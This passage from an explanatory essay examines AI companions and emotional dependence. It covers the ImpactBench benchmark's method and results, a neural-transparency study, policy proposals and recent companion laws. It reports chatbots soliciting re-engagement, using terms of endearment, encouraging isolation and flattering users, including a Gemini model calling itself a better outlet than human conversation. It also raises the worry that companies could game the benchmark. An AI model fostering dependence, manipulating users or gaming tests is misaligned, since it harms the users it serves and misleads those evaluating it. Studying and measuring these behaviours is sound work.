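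About half of the participants saw the chart before they chatted, and they rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But they revised their instructions no more often than the other participants, built chatbots that were not measurably different, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They did report more trust in their chatbot afterwards, at 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 for the others.

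Even the effect on trust is doubtful. The chart group had slightly higher trust before they saw the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The final difference in trust was the only significant result among ten comparisons, and only narrowly so. If the effect is real, it is concerning, because people who trust a chatbot more without understanding it better are less protected than before. In Fang and colleagues' trial, those who trusted ChatGPT more also became more dependent on it.

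Pataranutaporn responded that "transparency alone is not enough". He told the MIT Media Lab about a follow-up study that charts how a model's activations drift during a conversation. He said people who saw the drift became significantly better at anticipating changes in the chatbot's behaviour and were less likely to be overconfident, but he gave no figures. Charting the drift is better suited to companions, which may start out honest and become sycophantic after many messages.

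### How ImpactBench works

Neural transparency is for people who write their own instructions. For everyone else, Pataranutaporn wants researchers to test models and publish the results as a label like those on food, so that parents can see how sycophantic or toxic a model is. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the project, ImpactBench, launched in October 2026. The Media Lab runs it with partners including the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley.

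ImpactBench is a benchmark, or standard test, of whether a model's behaviour supports or undermines its users, rather than how capable the model is. Pataranutaporn gives the example of a model that excels at mathematics but teaches it badly because it gives away the answers. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), with Pataranutaporn as senior author, describe the method and first results in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They collected 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour, from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. A model passes a positive metric by showing a helpful behaviour, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping, and a negative metric by avoiding a harmful one.

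One of the negative metrics, from a set of 15 on emotional dependence, covers soliciting re-engagement, or sending messages that invite the user to keep talking or come back. For the test, a language model writes three situations in which the behaviour might occur and adapts each for a teenager and an adult. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six exchanges. It has secret instructions to provoke the behaviour and makes certain moves at fixed points, so that every chatbot faces a similar test. A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then checks whether the behaviour occurred in the conversation.

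The metric covered 60 conversations, one for each of ten chatbots in each of six scenarios. The chatbot avoided soliciting re-engagement in only one of them, a pass rate of 1.7%.

This ImpactBench metric may be too broad, since nearly every chatbot fails it. Chatbots often end a reply by asking a question or offering more help, and a judge could count either as an invitation to continue. Outside experts who reviewed some of ImpactBench's other metrics asked the team to distinguish long, productive use from engagement that interferes with someone's well-being. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, defined a much narrower behaviour, sending emotional messages just as the user is saying goodbye. A chatbot that asks a follow-up question and one that makes a user feel guilty for leaving could both fail ImpactBench's metric, but only the second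 is clearly manipulative.

Other results on dependence are harder to dismiss. Models avoided pet names and terms of endearment in only 13.3% of conversations, and avoided responses that could encourage social isolation in 23.3%. In one conversation, a simulated user complained about a sister who gave unwanted advice. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed it, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". It also said that it lacked human empathy, so its reply might not have broken a rule against claiming feelings, like the one Maes proposes.

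### The main results

Across 48,540 conversations, models showed the helpful behaviour 68.7% of the time but avoided the harmful one only 53.1% of the time. They were weakest at supporting learning, where they often did the work for the student, and comparatively good at protecting privacy. They differed far more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. Scores for avoiding harm ranged from 29.8% to 68.4%, so a buyer would learn more from them than from the scores for helpfulness.

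Models avoided harmful behaviour slightly more often with simulated teenagers than with adults. But they were 20 percentage points less likely to give teenagers emotional support while avoiding behaviour that builds dependence, such as professing personal affection. That metric used 30 conversations per age group, so the gap amounts to six conversations, which is enough to justify more testing but too few to establish a real difference between the age groups.

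The label condenses all this into letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall, despite an F for promoting learning and a D− for promoting users' agency. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* advises readers to focus on the areas that matter to them instead of naming a best model, but the overall grade at the top of the label encourages them to rank models by a single result.

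That grade also depends on how the team weights the metrics. Two large benchmarks, one on child safety and one on chatbot harms in general, supply more than half of the 349 negative metrics, while the set on emotional dependence supplies about 3%. The team therefore recalculated the scores with every benchmark counting equally.

| Harmful behaviour avoided | Every conversation counts equally | Every benchmark counts equally |
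|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Luna falls from second place to fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 rises from fourth to second, but Terra stays first and the three worst models stay at the bottom. Readers can use the label to tell good models from bad ones, but not to rank models with similar scores. The overall ranking is also not a good guide for someone worried about dependence, because Claude Sonnet 5 did best at avoiding the harmful behaviours in that set, with 59.7%, but did not lead overall.

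### How far to trust the scores

The judge is one of the ranked models and comes from the same company as the top-ranked model. Language models can give higher scores to answers that resemble their own, so a second judge from another company would be a useful check. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the project, and two of the ten models are Google's, although neither scored especially well.

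The team compared the judge's verdicts with those of people. Its own experts agreed with 70 of 87 verdicts, disagreed with six and were unsure about the rest. A majority of outside experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, but that figure probably comes from 36 conversations, because only those had several outside raters. The experts also disagreed among themselves, especially about what counts as helping someone learn. Some questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful, which is a disagreement about values that better judging cannot settle.

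The larger difficulty is that the chatbots' users were all simulated. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure the chatbots' behaviour, not its effects on users, and that six exchanges cannot show dependence developing. The simulated users were also trying to make the models fail, so the failure rates do not estimate how often the models would fail in ordinary use. Researchers would have to follow real users to find out whether people become less dependent on models with better grades.

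The team also tested general-purpose models without the memory, instructions and safeguards that companies add to their products. An app such as Replika or Character.AI could instruct a model with a good grade to play a possessive lover. A parent who relied on the grade would then misjudge the product their child was using.

Pataranutaporn accepts much of this. He told the Ryan Institute on Complexity that the long-term effects of AI are still unknown, and that the benchmark will have to change as new problems appear. In the meantime, he would test for behaviour that psychology already gives reason to worry about, such as flattery that ignores reality. Such tests can reasonably support a warning, but a letter grade implies more precision than they can provide.

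He also has a partial answer to the objection that information alone may not change what people do. AI companies already compete for the highest scores on capability tests, and he hopes they will compete on human impact too. A label could then make companions safer even if few users read it. The endorsements on the homepage of MIT Media Lab's ImpactBench come from a member of the European Parliament, a venture capitalist and the heads of several AI organisations, but not from the companies whose models the project ranks. Competition could also encourage companies to train for the test. A model that no longer used pet names or invited people back would score better on dependence, even if its users stayed just as attached to it.

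## Taxes, adaptive rules and legislation

A label leaves parents and companies to act on the scores. In a 2024 essay, Pataranutaporn and Mahari also considered what governments could do. They suggested several policies, most of them in a few sentences, and complained that lawmakers had shown little interest in the problem. In a March 2025 podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, Mahari said that the essay "didn't really offer concrete solutions".

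### A tax on engagement

Mahari and Pataranutaporn suggested that a tax on engagement with AI could encourage people to use it regularly but for short periods. The money would pay for places where people meet, such as art centres and parks, much as state lotteries help pay for education. They did not say who would pay the tax or what would count as engagement.

Suppose a company charges $20 a month and owes 10 cents in tax for every hour a subscriber spends talking to its companion. It would owe $1 for someone who talks for 10 hours a month and $10, half the fee, for someone who talks for 100 hours. The company would have a reason to discourage very heavy use, but it could also charge heavy users more, and some of those people have nobody else to talk to. Mahari himself told Pondering AI that the tax might make everything worse if companies passed it on to the most vulnerable users.

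Six ten-minute chats would cost as much under an hourly tax as one hour-long chat, so the tax would not favour short sessions unless the rate rose as a session went on. Even then the benefit is uncertain, because long sessions are only weakly linked to loneliness and may be a result of it. Governments would also have to decide whether to tax a student's hour of revision with ChatGPT. If they exempted it, someone would have to sort private conversations into taxable and exempt ones.

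### Warnings, safeguards and testing

In their essay, Mahari and Pataranutaporn thought that warnings modeled on the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets could point out the danger of addiction and make AI less appealing as a replacement for people. But cigarette warnings describe a harm that scientists have established. The evidence supports warning that some people find AI companions hard to give up, but not that companions cause lasting loneliness.

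They expected more from "regulation by design", which meets regulatory aims by building safeguards into the product. Their example is a toy made too large to fit in an infant's mouth. A companion built this way would be less desirable as a substitute for people but still useful for other things. They named two techniques that might help. Alignment tuning trains a model to fit human preferences, and developers could extend it to make models less addictive. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a model produces its answers, which might let developers find and remove the parts responsible for harmful behaviour.

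This is harder than the toy comparison suggests, because there is no agreed measure of how addictive a companion is, whereas a toymaker can measure a part with a ruler. Alignment tuning is also difficult because people often prefer to hear that they are right, so training on their preferences can produce the flattery that the safeguard is meant to remove.

Safeguards can also hurt people who are already attached. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotionally expressive, users protested and some reported a sense of loss. OpenAI then restored the intimate features and strengthened its safety measures. Something similar happened with Replika. A law that required such changes would need to bring them in gradually.

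Mahari and Pataranutaporn wanted researchers and policymakers to agree on standard ways of testing models with real people, including vulnerable groups, to find out which ones are addictive. Pataranutaporn's ImpactBench does some of this testing, but with simulated users, without putting vulnerable people at risk.

### Rules that adapt to the user

The most original proposal relies on "legal dynamism", the idea that laws can adjust automatically as circumstances change. Trading curbs on stock exchanges already work this way, pausing trading after a large fall in prices. Mahari and Pataranutaporn imagined a companion that could become more charming or flirtatious if its user wanted, as long as the user showed no signs of isolation or addiction. Mahari compared this to a speed limit that changes with the weather and the traffic. Human drivers could not keep up with such frequent changes, but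 a self-driving car could receive a new limit every mile.

Suppose that Ana moves to a new city and starts talking to an AI companion for 40 minutes a day, while spending about ten hours a week with other people. The rule lets the companion flirt unless a user averages more than two hours a day with it for two weeks and has halved the time they spend with others. Two months later, Ana is talking to the companion for two and a half hours a day and seeing people for four hours a week. She meets both conditions, so the companion stops flirting, stops sending the first message and encourages her to make plans with someone.

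The company can read Ana's two and a half hours from its own records, but it cannot see her social life. It would have to ask her about it regularly, infer it from her messages, or collect data from her phone about her movements and calls. Ana can lie if she wants the flirting to continue, her messages may be misleading, and phone data would also expose the people she meets. Any of these methods would give the company a record of when Ana is lonely, which it could also use to sell her a more expensive subscription when she is most vulnerable. Mahari acknowledged that the same data could be used to protect users or take advantage of them.

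Mistakes would be common even with a fairly accurate test. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 users are becoming isolated. A test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag 95. About 70% of the people who lost their companion's affection would have lost it by mistake. Ana might have been one of them if she was at home with a broken leg and the companion was helping her through it.

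Mahari also suggested a simpler rule based only on hours of use. After six hours in a day, the service would show a message checking whether the user was all right, or lock the user out for a day or two. This rule needs far less data, but hours are a poor indicator of who is in trouble. A strict cap could restrict the contented heavy users in Liu and colleagues' survey and miss the lonelier people who used chatbots less. A dismissible message does less harm than a lockout when the user is not in trouble, so it is easier to justify on present evidence.

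### Liberty and consent

All these policies interfere with something liberal states usually leave alone. Mahari and Pataranutaporn raise this objection themselves, comparing laws against loving an AI to laws against adultery, which they think societies were right to reject. Drawing on Sherry Turkle's work, they ask who has the right to say "that what you like is not what you deserve". They also note that even free societies ban some things absolutely, such as child sexual abuse material.

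Mahari told Pondering AI that the objection is stronger for companions than for smoking. Smokers harm the people around them and can cost the public money in medical care, whereas someone who spends every evening with a companion may harm only themselves, and may not agree that they are harmed at all. Gaia Bernstein, however, has argued that companions are a distinct public health crisis, according to the moderator of a panel held by Brookings (2026). Such a crisis would justify much stronger intervention, but studies have not yet shown the widespread harm that this view assumes.

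Mahari and Pataranutaporn answer the objection by doubting that people can meaningfully consent to these relationships, partly because for many people the alternative is "nothing at all". This is a weak argument for restricting companions. A person with only one job offer can still accept it freely, and withdrawing the offer would not make them freer. If the problem is that lonely people have no alternative to AI companions, the remedy is to provide one.

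Their other reason is an imbalance of power. The model has learned from a vast amount of human culture and can adapt to each user's weaknesses, while the user knows little about how it works. This reason is more persuasive, but it supports regulating how companies treat users, not whom users may love. A state could forbid companions from making users feel guilty for leaving without taking a view on whether people should have AI companions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) describes a similar argument by Clare Huntington of Columbia Law School, who points out that family law already intervenes in human relationships to deal with abuse, neglect and imbalances of power.

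Mahari and Pataranutaporn also admit that regulation could punish people who need company, or drive providers to countries with looser rules. Mahari noted that large language models are hard to build but easy to turn into companions, so small foreign services could easily replace any that a government restricts. Both think the most effective solution would address loneliness and boredom directly, though Mahari added that "we're probably not going to fix loneliness".

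### What Pataranutaporn still asks of governments

Pataranutaporn has made few specific requests since, and he did not name a law he wanted in the 2026 podcast. The Ryan Institute on Complexity's host reported his view that governments, researchers and non-profit organisations should be involved, perhaps through incentives or regulation and through research into which safeguards work. Pataranutaporn himself said that this was the role of institutions and government, but that there was "a lot of question whether they will step up".

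Pataranutaporn's current work still includes some of the 2024 ideas. The warning has become the nutrition label, testing has become ImpactBench, and his limits on AI characters for children are a form of regulation by design. He did not mention the engagement tax or adaptive rules in that interview. In 2025, Mahari still found adaptive rules promising but was unsure whether the tax would help or do harm.

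A case study the two later wrote for MIT leaves more options open. In *Blog 6*, the student blogger dylandiracnintunze (2025) reproduces its discussion questions, which cover engagement caps, measures of users' well-being, certification of ethical AI and age restrictions. One question concerns an elderly person who finds real comfort in an AI companion while their family worries that it is replacing human contact. These are exercises for students, so they do not show which policies the two support.

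### Companion laws in late 2026

Lawmakers have become interested in the issue. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. There is no sign that the essay caused this. Fraser and colleagues trace the California and New York laws to the suicides of teenagers who had intense relationships with chatbots, and say the victims' parents and lawyers contributed to the legislation.

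SB 243, California's first companion law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must tell users that companions may not be suitable for some minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

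The table compares this law with others, and with federal bills as they stood in August 2026, according to JCOTS.

| Law or bill | Status | Main rules for companions | Nearest idea from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Enacted 2025 | Suicide procedure; suitability notice; break reminders for known minors | Warnings and required safeguards |
| California, later laws | Signed September 2026 | Limits on chatbot sessions, to protect children | Required safeguards |
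| New York | Enacted 2025 | Suicide procedure; regular reminders to all users that the chatbot is not human | Warnings and required safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Enacted 2024 | Disclosure that the user is dealing with AI | Warnings, but only about what the product is |
| KIDS Act, US | Passed the House | Disclosure; crisis information and break reminders for minors | Warnings |
| SAFE BOTs Act, US | Introduced | Similar rules for minors; a four-year study of their mental health | Warnings and research on a vulnerable group |
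| GUARD Act, US | Introduced | Ban on minors using AI companions; age checks | None |

Neither the 2025 state laws nor the federal bills contain an engagement tax. The closest they come to an adaptive rule is the duty to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, which makes the chatbot's behaviour depend on the user's state of mind. Fraser and colleagues report that under OpenAI's voluntary policies, ChatGPT should also respond to signs of mania, delusion and emotional reliance on the chatbot. But OpenAI can change these policies at any time, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the model follows them.

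California considered a much stricter form of regulation by design, the LEAD for Kids Act, which would have kept children from using any companion that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct (DLA Piper, 2025). Few companies could have met that standard, because a language model's answers are unpredictable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it could amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots. He promised to work on new legislation, and in September 2026 he signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. These limits resemble the usage caps that Mahari and the case study discuss. The new laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to the Associated Press's *New California Laws Aim to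 Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

Most of this legislation focuses on minors. In 2025, Mahari worried that governments would protect children and people with mental illness but overlook the possibility that everyone is vulnerable. The focus on minors is partly political. JCOTS notes that a White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

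New York's AI companion law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for purposes such as efficiency or research, whereas California's exempts only those used solely for such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT but that New York's might not. That would be a large gap, since most of the grief expressed on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI over updates concerned ChatGPT.

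The policy options that JCOTS offers Virginia's legislators are closer to the 2024 essay than any of the laws in the table are. By default, every chatbot would limit sycophancy, make no claims to human feelings and avoid romantic conversation, but adults could turn on the intimate features through an account. Users could leave a chat without obstruction and would see a summary of their use. This is regulation by design, and it also answers much of the liberal objection because adults keep the choice. It would do less for people who are already attached, because they would probably turn everything back on.

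Australia's online safety code partly addresses the problem of foreign providers. Fraser and colleagues explain that it also applies to platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to comply. A regulator that cannot reach a small companion service may therefore still be able to reach the platform that supplies its model. However, the code mainly targets harmful content, such as material about self-harm, so it would not stop a companion from encouraging dependence in polite language.

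### The limits of reminders

Disclosure is the most common requirement, probably because it is inexpensive and leaves people free to keep using companions. But most users already know they are talking to an AI, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that reminders may help some of them but are not enough. Huntington makes the same criticism in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* and says the bigger danger is that people attach to companions as they do to other humans.

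California's break reminder will also miss most use because it appears after three hours of continuing conversation. The Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up study typically spent around half an hour a day on it at the start of the study. A teenager who chats for 40 minutes before school and an hour at night might never see the reminder.

A reminder that nobody is there could distress a lonely person while they are confiding something painful. It could also make a company seem more honest without making its product safer. Researchers could test both possibilities by randomly assigning users to receive reminders or not, and legislators should ask for such trials before requiring more frequent reminders.

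### Product liability

The law could make companies pay when a companion causes harm, instead of specifying how companions must behave. Steigman (2026), in *Addictive by Design?*, summarises a proposal by Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to apply product-liability law to companions. A user could sue over a design defect, such as a feature that encourages addiction, or over a company's failure to warn of emotional harm. Gordon-Tapiero argues that lawsuits would set safety standards and reveal information that lawmakers could use later. Courts would first have to accept that software is a product, which is still disputed.

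Liability answers the liberal objection well because it leaves people free to choose a companion but holds the company responsible for its design. It also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how many hours of use are safe. In *This Is Not a Game*, Packin and Chagal-Feferkorn (2025) propose combining liability with required safeguards and restrictions on manipulative engagement loops, so that the law could also help prevent harm.

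But a plaintiff would have to show that the companion caused the harm, and studies have not yet settled whether heavy use causes harm. The public also learns from a lawsuit only if it gets far enough, and Megan Garcia's ended in a confidential settlement.

SB 243 makes it easier for some users to sue. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law's rules can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and can still bring other legal claims. A family could therefore sue over the lack of a suicide-prevention procedure without proving that the whole product was defective. The law would do little for someone who had slowly lost touch with friends, because it does not prohibit AI companions from encouraging dependence.
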